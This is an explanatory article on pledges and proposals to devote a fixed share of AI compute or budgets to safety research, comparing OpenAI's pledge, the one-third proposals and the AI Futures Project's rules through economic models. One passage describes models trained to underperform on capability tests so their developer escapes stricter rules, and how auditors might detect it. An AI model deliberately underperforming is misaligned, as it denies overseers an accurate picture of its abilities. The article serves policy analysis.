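# Promises to spend a fixed share on safety, in AI and other engineering industries

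## What a promise to spend a fixed share on safety consists of

A promise to spend a fixed share on safety commits an organisation, usually a company, to putting a stated fraction of its resources into preventing harm from what it builds. In artificial intelligence the resource is most often compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but it can also be money or staff time. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on keeping superhuman AI aligned with human intentions. In 2024 a group of scientists called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The economist Gan cites both in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Drug developers, aircraft makers, nuclear engineers and corporate security departments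 also spend part of their budgets on safety, so the AI figures can be compared with theirs.

The arithmetic is a single division:

safety share = resources spent on safety ÷ a stated total, over a stated period

The numerator of the promised share is whatever work counts as safety. The denominator might be all of a company's compute, only its research compute, its revenue or its IT budget. A promise of "20 percent" without further detail leaves both undefined, which causes most of the difficulty with these promises.

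### Pledges, proposals, laws and observed ratios

Percentages of this kind can be pledges or proposals, though people quote them as if they were all the same. OpenAI's 20 percent was a public pledge about its own spending, so the company could break it. The scientists' one third was a proposal by outsiders, which a company can ignore without breaking a promise.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is also a proposal, but a more detailed one. The group, which publishes forecasts and policy ideas about AI, suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. If the government adopted that rule, companies would be legally required to follow it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip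 companies agreed to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess the controls, but as Gan points out, they committed no particular amount of compute to safety research.

Some ratios are observations rather than promises. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the figure had been 3 percent a week later, Anthropic would not have broken a promise. Similarly, the share of IT budgets that companies spend on security describes what they usually do, and using it as a target requires a further argument.

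### What a lab does with its compute

Two ordinary measures of compute are installed capacity and chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures installed capacity by counting the chips a company has running in data centres and weighting them by how powerful they are, with Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses chip-hours in its plan for AI companies to publish regular accounts of their compute.

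A company's computing capacity exceeds the compute it uses partly because some chips sit idle as spares, during downtime, or in new racks that the company hasn't yet switched on. Dean and Larsen put idle compute at 7 percent of capacity in a made-up set of accounts. A fifth of that company's capacity would be 20 units out of every 100, and a fifth of its compute in use would be 18.6.

Gan sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Inference means running a finished model to serve customers, such as by answering questions or writing code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, while safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. These two kinds of research together make up research compute. All three uses compete for the same chips, so unless the lab buys more, extra compute for safety has to come from inference or capability research.

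A lab's own staff also use inference, running finished models as coding assistants, for instance, or to test a new system. Dean and Larsen divide this internal inference between capability and safety, depending on whether it does much to advance capabilities. Counting all inference as serving customers would make research compute look smaller than it is, and safety's share of it larger.

### A lab with 100 units of compute

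Gan's model of AI development starts with a lab that has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. These numbers are assumptions. Anthropic's observed safety share, 6 percent of research compute, would be 3.3 of this lab's 55 research units.

The lab's safety share can correctly be given as 5 percent of all compute or as 9.1 percent of research compute (5 ÷ 55). A press office would presumably use the higher figure and a critic the lower one.

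In this lab, the famous figure of twenty percent of all compute comes to 20 units, and the other famous figure, one third of research compute, comes to 18.3. The scientists were talking about budgets, so applying their fraction to chips is a slight stretch. The one-third share is slightly smaller here, despite being the larger fraction, because it applies only to research compute. Either share would roughly quadruple the compute that safety research gets.

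| | Safety compute (units) | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab as it stands | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
| One third of research compute | 18.3 | 18.3% | 33.3% |
| One fifth of all compute | 20 | 20% | 36.4% |

The near tie depends on how much of its compute the lab devotes to research. A third of research compute equals a fifth of all compute when research takes 60 percent of the total. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At those shares, a third of research compute would be about 25 percent of all compute in 2024 and about 16.7 percent in 2025.

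The table also assumes that the extra safety compute comes out of capability research, which keeps research compute at 55 units. If the lab instead takes it from the compute that serves customers, each unit moved into safety also adds to research compute, so safety has to reach 25 units before it is a third of research (25 ÷ 75). The promise of a fifth of all compute requires 20 units for safety wherever they come from.

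### Filling in the rest of the promise

How much compute a fixed share amounts to depends on who promises it, because the share is taken from the promiser's own total. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of Google's AI chips. On that estimate, if Google promised 20 percent of its compute to safety and spent it all inside DeepMind, the promise would amount to more than 40 percent of DeepMind's compute.

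A promise to spend a fixed share on safety needs a rule for which borderline work counts. In Dean and Larsen's made-up accounts, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4 percent of compute, and automated classifiers that watch customers' conversations for misuse take another 4 percent. The company's safety share is 8 percent if running the classifiers counts as safety, and 4 percent if only the research does. Research that makes a model both safer and more capable is harder to classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track perfectly.

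The denominator is no easier to define. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and whether that compute counts as OpenAI's is debatable. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's part might have raised OpenAI's 2025 total by around 25 percent. Adding 25 units of such compute to the example lab's total would lower its safety share from 5 percent to 4 and raise a promise of 20 percent of all compute from 20 units to 25. The lab would have a fair reason to leave those chips out, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, a developer may have no operational control over them and so no way to move them into research. A promise of a share of research compute avoids this dispute, since the extra chips only serve customers.

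But safety's share of research compute can rise without any new safety work. Dean and Larsen want companies to move compute out of capability research, and in their illustration capability research drops from 66 percent of total compute to 20 percent. If the example lab cut capability research from 50 units to 20 and gave the other 30 to customers, safety research would still have 5 units, but its share of research compute would rise from 9.1 percent to 20 percent. This wouldn't help people who want more safety research, though slower capability research may well make the world safer, which is some people's goal.

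The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in money, staff or compute. Epoch AI has divided the spending of three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, although it could not separate out staff for Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic itself said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into safety. For example, a lab could have a third of its scientists working on safety and accurately report that safety uses 5 percent of its compute.

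The period can be anything from a week, as in Anthropic's estimate, to the four years of OpenAI's pledge. Shares measured over short periods are noisy. If the example lab borrows 20 units from customers for a big training run, safety drops from 9.1 to 6.7 percent of research compute that week, even though safety researchers have as many chips as before. Long periods let a company delay giving safety its share. A lab that promises an average of 20 percent over a year could give safety 5 units for nine months and 65 units for the last three, and still average exactly 20.

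A floor is a minimum that the lab must reach in every month or quarter and may exceed, so the lab can't leave its safety spending until the end. This matters in Gan's model because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, and a lab that waits until the final quarter misses that protection.

Finally, somebody has to check whether the company keeps its promise. This could be the company itself, a government agency, an outside auditor or, if the company publishes enough, the public. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed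 outside evaluators who would monitor measurements like these. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6 percent still rests on best-effort labels, and that the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload."

### Shares, sums and results

A promised share grows with the company, unlike a fixed amount. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent rises from 5 units to 10 after six months and 20 after a year. If the lab had promised a flat 5 units, that would be only 1.25 percent of its compute by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates similar growth at OpenAI, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Five percent of the first total, kept as a fixed number of chips, would have been about 0.3 percent of the second. The wording can decide which kind of promise a company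 has made, since "20 percent of our compute" is a share, while "20 percent of the compute we have today" is a fixed amount.

Shares and sums are both input targets, which commit a company to spending a certain amount, whereas an outcome target commits it to a result. The AI Futures Project cites aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. An aircraft maker must meet this limit regardless of how much it spends. The group suggests a similar ceiling for AI, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, and regards compute shares as an imperfect stand-in for it. It proposes compute shares anyway because an auditor can count chips, whereas estimating a monthly risk of catastrophe requires judgement.

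A company has kept a promise of this kind if its safety spending reached the promised share over the whole promised period, calculated with the numerator and denominator it announced at the start. A measurement of the promise is meaningful only if it could have exposed a failure. This requires definitions the company fixed before counting began, records of both the numerator and the denominator for the full period, and a checker with enough access to find a shortfall and the freedom to publish it.

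## Whether to promise a share, a sum or a result

The case for promising a share starts from the claim that AI companies, left alone, will spend too little on safety. If an AI system causes a disaster, the company that built it can lose at most everything it owns, while other people may lose far more. When the company sets its safety budget, it will tend to count only its own losses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, thinks this gap is so large that leaving the labs to themselves is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that another arrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes a similar point about computer security and describes the firms' underinvestment as rational, since much of the damage falls on others.

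Competition probably makes this worse. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and one moves 15 units of compute from capability research to safety. Everyone becomes a little safer, including the other lab, but only the lab that moved the compute falls behind. Gan lists several economic models of why developers in an AI race may neglect safety. A pledge by one company doesn't remove this pressure, which is a reason to doubt that the company will keep the pledge.

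The pressure would be weaker if every lab made the same promise, and in that case a share has an advantage over a sum. Suppose two labs have 100 and 25 units of compute. If each gives 20 percent to safety, they have 80 and 20 left, and the larger lab still has four times as much. If each gives 10 units, they have 90 and 15 left, and the larger lab now has six times as much. A share is also easy to state, and nobody has to renegotiate it as the lab grows.

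None of this shows that extra compute would improve safety much. The main shortage may be of good researchers or good ideas. Gan allows for this by assuming that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models the lab already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. On these assumptions, doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 percent of the total speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent speeds up learning by half. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, quadrupling would speed it up by only 10 percent.

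The reply is that even a 10 percent gain may be worth having if the danger is large enough. And a company short of people can promise a share of its staff or payroll, which would give it a reason to train more safety researchers.

### When a constant share is best

Suppose a company has a budget B and divides it between safety, S, and capability research, C. Suppose also that the value of what it builds is

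V = S^a × C^b, with S + C = B

The exponents show how much each kind of spending matters. If safety spending rises by 1 percent, V rises by about a percent, and if capability spending rises by 1 percent, V rises by about b percent. An extra dollar of safety therefore adds aV/S, and an extra dollar of capability research adds bV/C. The company should keep moving money towards whichever is higher until the two are equal:

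a/S = b/C, so S/B = a/(a + b)

The mathematical case for promising a share is that the budget does not appear in the answer. If a and b stay the same, a company should spend the same fraction on safety whether it has a million dollars or a hundred billion, while any fixed sum would be right for only one size of budget.

The formula also shows what someone has to believe to think a particular share is ideal. A share of 20 percent is ideal only if b = 4a, so that a 1 percent rise in capability spending adds as much value as a 4 percent rise in safety spending. A share of one third is ideal only if b = 2a. It's hard to see how anyone would measure a and b for a technology whose worst failures haven't happened yet, so the choice between the two figures is mostly a matter of judgement.

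The result also depends on how easily one kind of spending can stand in for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is exactly 1 for the formula above. A more general version gives

S/C = (a/b)^σ × (productivity of safety spending ÷ productivity of capability spending)^(σ − 1)

When σ is 1, the second bracket disappears, so the best share stays the same even if better algorithms make capability research far more productive. At any other value of σ, the best share changes. Suppose it starts at 20 percent, and then each dollar of capability research becomes twice as productive. If the two kinds of spending are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5), the best safety share rises to about 26 percent, because safety is now the bottleneck. If they are easy to substitute (σ = 2), it falls to about 11 percent. AI seems more likely to fit the first case, since a more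 capable model is worth little if nobody can control it. Any constant share would then eventually be too low.

Fixed costs also break the rule. A lab might need a testing team and a secure place to run dangerous experiments before any other safety spending does much good. If these cost F, the company should maximise (S − F)^a × C^b, and the best safety budget becomes

S = F + (B − F) × a/(a + b)

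If F is 10 units and a/(a + b) is 20 percent, a lab with a budget of 50 units should spend 18 on safety, or 36 percent. A lab with a budget of 1,000 should spend 208, or 20.8 percent. A flat promise of 20 percent is nearly right for a giant company but much too low for a small one. The obvious fix is to promise a sum for the fixed part and a share of the rest.

### The 37 percent rule in computer security

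Economists have a well-known model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its data, and it comes with a tempting percentage. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm does nothing more. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to p(z), so the firm's net gain is

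[v − p(z)] × L − z

The firm should go on spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, that no amount of money makes a breach impossible, and that extra security has no fixed costs. They also assume that the firm cares only about its average outcome, not its risk. For two broad families of the curve p(z), they prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss, and it is often much less. In one of their examples, an attack is sure to succeed without extra security, and L is $400,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach and saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more.

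The 37 percent rule is less general than its popularity suggests. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a curve that meets all the original conditions but for which the best spending is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Without one smoothness condition, that share can approach 100 percent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have since extended the rule to many more curves, though it can still fail for curves that don't meet their assumptions.

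The rule caps spending at 37 percent of the expected loss, not of the budget. A firm with an IT budget of $10 million and an expected loss of $1 million should spend at most $370,000 on protection, or 3.7 percent of the budget. If the same firm's expected loss were $30 million, the limit would be $11.1 million, more than the whole budget. So an AI lab can't use the rule to justify giving safety 37 percent of its chips, or any other fraction of them.

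Its original form also leaves out harm to other people. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) adds that harm and shows that it raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the loss others can expect. If a breach would cost the firm $1 million on average and everyone else $9 million, the limit rises from $370,000 to $3.7 million. A firm that counts only its own losses can therefore spend far too little. But Gordon and Loeb deliberately excluded catastrophic losses from their model, because people facing ruin care about more than the average loss, and ruin is what worries people most about AI.

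### What the danger might justify spending

Jones has tried to work out how much a whole country should spend when the possible loss is everyone's life. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everybody. The risk comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

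s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With numbers Jones regards as cautious, the calculation is 0.01 (effectiveness) × 1% (risk) × 180 = 1.8%, so spending at least that share of GDP could be worthwhile.

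In Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 percent, that money can remove at most half of it, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and that future generations count for nothing. The policy lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 percent, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if one future generation counts as much as the present one.

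Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average in the other runs was therefore about 12 percent. The 8.1 percent average doesn't show that the model supports either heavy spending or none, depending mostly on whether safety spending works.

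Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also arrive at a large number. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk were 1 percent, the low end of experts' estimates. That figure assumes the payment eliminates the danger, and research that might fail is worth less. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to people in the far future.

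These percentages are shares of national income or consumption, so they don't translate into shares of a lab's compute. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of that went to safety, it would cover less than a tenth of the 1 percent. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which suits a sum this large better than a company pledge does.

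### Where a lab's extra safety compute should come from

A lab that promises a larger share has to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models both options for the example lab with 100 units of compute, over an 18-month takeoff in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The danger is that humans permanently lose control, and it grows as AI becomes more capable.

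A regulator tries to make this catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. No new capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab. Customers may lose only a set percentage of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, which is 11.5 percent in the main case. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of customers' compute, so their share of compute can fall from 45 percent to 35.2 percent before they reach that limit (√(35.2/45) is about 0.885). The difference goes to safety, whose share rises from 5 percent to 14.8 percent.

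If the lab uses 14.8 percent of its compute for safety throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third and tapers to 5 percent by the middle of capability development, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Tapering works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. When the starting probability is 25 percent, tapering lowers it to 14 percent.

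These falls depend on assumed risks. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses 25 percent as a lower-risk case. The effectiveness of safety research is also assumed, and is set so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, giving it 14.5 percent of compute lowers the probability by just 1.1 percentage points, from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

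So far, all the compute for safety has come from customers. Taking it from capability research instead also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives. In the main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more of the danger than a unit taken from customers. But each percentage point moved this way also delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once that period ends.

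Which source is better depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers could use more than that once the takeoff period ends, the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they could use less, capability research should give some up as well. The threshold falls to 42.9 percent if extra compute is assumed to lose its value to customers more slowly, and rises to 239.9 percent if it is assumed to lose it faster. With a threshold above 100 percent, capability research is always the better source.

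Gan then turns to Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, which implies that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. This figure should be compared with a separate cut-off of 64 percent for capability research's share of compute. Above that cut-off, taking compute from research delays it so little that the loss is smaller than from taking compute from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan concludes from the filing that extra safety compute should come from capability research. The margin is fairly thin, though, because the 73 percent also includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work. If these take up more than nine of the 73 points, capability research falls below the cut-off.

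A company making a promise has to choose its share before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests how much this matters by trying 13 versions of safety research and finding the constant split whose worst case is least bad. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, that split is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the constant split a fully informed regulator would pick. In the other three, where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points even with the 11.5 percent limit on lost service. Safety work in these versions speeds up progress, so customers lose less, and an informed regulator could have chosen a larger safety share without exceeding the limit.

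That result supports a constant share only when the alternative is another constant share. Keeping safety at 14.8 percent throughout is 6.7 points worse than the tapering plan. Tapering isn't clearly right either, because in some earlier growth models that Gan discusses, a society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer. Whether the share rises or falls depends on how a model values future consumption and whether the danger ever ends.

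### Spending or results

Critics of spending targets argue, with some reason, that results are what matter. Two labs could each give safety 20 percent of their compute, and only one of them might become any safer. A fixed share can also become too high if safety spending becomes more effective, and a company bound to it would then overspend. When Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP.

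In ordinary markets, a regulator can sometimes let firms decide how much to spend. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, describes a model in which firms spend too little on security and clients can't see what they spend. The regulator can require a minimum level of spending or make firms bear more of their clients' losses from attacks. In the model, both rules lead to the same level of investment. Making firms bear more of the losses seems better where it works, because firms usually know more than the regulator about which protections are worth buying.

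It would work badly for the worst AI disasters, because a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills them. A year without a catastrophe also barely helps anyone tell a lab that keeps to a risk limit from one that breaks it. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month. A lab at that limit has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a lab running twice the permitted risk still has a 78 percent chance. The regulator would therefore have to rely on estimates of the risk, and the labs may have the best information for making them.

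For this reason a spending promise, though crude, is worth having where nobody can yet measure success. Where a company can measure something useful, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, it should promise that result instead. For everything else, promising a sum to cover the fixed costs plus a share of the remaining budget makes more sense than promising a share alone. This amount should be a minimum, although a company may treat it as a maximum once it has met it. With a 20 percent share, a lab with 100 units of compute and 10 units of fixed safety costs would promise 28 units, which is the 10 units plus 20 percent of the remaining 90.

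## The shares that have been proposed for AI

The best-known share proposed for AI safety is one third. It comes from a short paper that 24 researchers posted in October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. The call got some attention because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the computer scientists whose work led to modern AI. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2024 with the same fraction.

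The denominator is the budget for AI research and development, so it leaves out what a company spends on serving customers. The numerator is broad, since the research problems Bengio and colleagues list include reducing bias as well as keeping models honest, understanding their inner workings and testing them for dangerous abilities. A company could spend a good part of its third on fairness and still do what they ask.

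Their main reason is that companies and governments put vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. They also think some safety problems need research breakthroughs that more capable models are unlikely to bring by themselves. The *Science* version adds an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.

The 2023 paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but its proposal doesn't require equal funding. A company that gives safety exactly a third can spend the other two thirds, twice as much, on capabilities. Equal funding would mean giving safety a half, which the words "at least" allow.

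### The International Dialogues statement

The same month, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In a joint statement, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading AI developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D". They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whoever pays, and said that adequate safety would require immense research progress.

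Six of the 19 signatories, including Bengio, also co-wrote the October paper, so the signatures are only partly independent support for the number.

The statement's English and Chinese versions differ slightly on what developers should do. In the English version, the one-third share goes to "AI safety". In the Chinese version, it goes to AI safety research and comes specifically out of research and development funds. A company that runs expensive filters to catch misuse could try to count their cost toward the share under the English wording, but would have a harder time doing so under the Chinese wording.

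The request to governments is vaguer, because neither version specifies what total the share applies to. Suppose a government spends $3 billion a year on AI research, of which $900 million goes to universities and non-profits. A third of the whole budget is $1 billion, more than those institutions now receive for all AI research, while a third of their own funding is $300 million. The signatories probably meant the larger figure, since they ask developers for a third of all their AI research and development, but a government that wanted to spend less could choose the smaller one.

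Some people rejected the premise of these proposals rather than the number. VentureBeat's report on the October paper said that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, had pushed back against Bengio and Hinton's warnings and argued that current risks don't call for such urgent measures. His argument would apply to spending a tenth of the budget as much as to spending a third. Bengio and colleagues argue in the paper that waiting is dangerous. People took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, they write, and with AI "decades could be too long". Neither argument helps much in choosing between a third and, say, a fifth.

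### The AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 percent

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal of this kind in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The project then spent most of a week drafting rules that the government could impose on American companies, which it presented as tentative ideas.

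One proposed rule reserves at least 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The publication requirement is mainly meant to discourage companies from labeling capability research as safety research, since competitors would see the results.

The group gives both percentages as examples and doesn't want the government to start with 25. It suggests starting the safety minimum at around 5 percent, which it considers low enough to be harmless even if companies secretly spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to something like 25 percent if the arrangement advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much. For a pilot, the group suggests between 5 and 20 percent.

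The government would also measure how capable the companies' models are, including those they haven't released, and adjust the minimums accordingly. The group suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a single scale, ideally with some private tests so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might still train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid stricter minimums. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

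The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing would already be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All support starting a moderate version now, so that governments and companies learn how to run it.

A proposal on an internet forum in November 2026 also used 25 percent, tied to a capability index, but the number came from nuclear plants. Other proposals are for an amount of money rather than a share. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

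### The proposals on one scale

The table applies these proposals to the example lab with 100 units of compute. It treats the scientists' budgets as compute and assumes the extra safety compute comes from capability research. It also includes equal funding for safety and capabilities, for comparison.

| | Safety (units) | Capability research (units) | Customers (units) | Safety's share of research compute |
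|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab as it stands | 5 | 50 | 45 | 9.1% |
| One third of R&D (both 2023 texts) | 18.3 | 36.7 | 45 | 33.3% |
| Equal funding | 27.5 | 27.5 | 45 | 50% |
| AI Futures Project, 70% and 25% | 25 | 5 | 70 | 83.3% |

The AI Futures Project's 25 percent can give safety more compute than the scientists' one third, because it is a share of all compute and not just of research. If a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 to serve customers, 30 are left for research. Safety would get 25 of those 30, or 83 percent, under the AI Futures Project's proposal, and 10 under the scientists' rule.

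The two proposals differ even more in how much they cut capability research. The one-third rule cuts it by about a quarter, from 50 units to 36.7, while the AI Futures Project's minimums cut it by nine tenths.

Most of that difference comes from the 70 percent for customers. Without it, the lab could take the extra 20 units of safety compute from customers and leave capability research at 50. Safety would then have 25 of 75 research units, or one third. So a 25 percent safety minimum on its own can have the same effect as the scientists' proposal.

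A safety share is a poor measure of how strict a rule is. The group's simplest option, a temporary pause on improving models, is the strictest rule, yet its safety share could be zero. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for outside customers, which would leave none for safety research.

### How much each proposal would slow AI down

Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff gives a rough idea of the delay each proposal would cause. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. If that research gets a constant x percent of all compute, the takeoff lasts

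T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months

The answer is 18 months when x is 50. The one-third rule reduces x to 36.7, so the answer becomes 19.8 months, less than two months longer. The AI Futures Project's 5 percent gives 33.1 months.

That last figure is probably too high, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes in its own modelling that this spillover is equivalent to giving capability research another 5 percent of compute. With x at 10, the takeoff lasts 28.2 months, still ten months longer than at full speed.

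The AI Futures Project itself objects, with good reason, that constant shares add most of the extra time too early. Gan's model shows the same problem. At full speed, the first half of capability development takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. With capability research at 5 percent of compute, the first half takes about 29 months and the second about 4. Nearly all of the delay comes in the first half, but Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second. Even 5 percent of compute eventually produces fast progress, because the lab's compute keeps growing and its models keep getting better at research.

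The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems could help with safety research. This is compatible with Gan's finding that safety research should come early, because a lab could do most of its safety work at the start and slow its capability research near the end. However, no pair of constant shares would make a lab do both.

The group still sees an advantage in constant shares over its preferred system, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk. The same share applies to every company, so a hostile government would find it hard to use the requirement against a company it disliked. Risk assessments rely on judgement, which makes bias harder to prove.

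*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs racing for commercial leadership. When every lab gives safety 25 percent of its compute but nothing limits capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. When all the labs instead follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to serve their joint interests, it falls to 4.1 percent, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. Both results depend on assumed risks and an assumed prize for winning, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the size of the gap suggests that the customer minimum in the AI Futures Project's plan matters more than the safety minimum.

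### Whether evidence supports any of the numbers

Bengio and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at one third. Their estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety is a reason to think the field neglects safety, but it would support a quarter or a half just as well. The estimate also counts papers, so it is weak evidence about spending. If safety's share of spending did match its share of publications, reaching a third would mean multiplying the safety budget by roughly 11 to 33.

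One third is best understood as a round figure that tells companies to treat safety as one of their main jobs. Using a number for this is reasonable, because companies can easily agree to "spend much more on safety" and then ignore it, whereas anyone can see that 6 percent is less than a third. But a company that reached 30 percent would have done nearly everything the authors could reasonably hope for, and the missing few points shouldn't be seen as a danger in themselves.

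No number stands out in Gan's model either. Compared with a lab that gives safety 5 percent of all its compute, a lab learns about safety 46 percent faster at 18.3 percent, 62 percent faster at 25 percent and 79 percent faster at a third. Each extra percentage point helps a little less than the one before, and there is no share at which safety research suddenly starts or stops helping. This smooth curve is an assumption, and real safety research might have thresholds that nobody has found yet.

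The AI Futures Project justifies its starting figure of 5 percent by saying that the worst case would be tolerable. Its 25 percent is more of a target, which experience could change. This seems the most sensible way to choose a share when so little evidence exists, but it works better for the customer minimum than for the safety minimum. The government can use a capability index to judge whether AI is still advancing too fast and, if so, raise the 70 percent customer minimum. The index doesn't measure the quality of safety research, so somebody would have to judge that separately before raising the safety minimum from 5 percent to 25.

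### What companies have accepted

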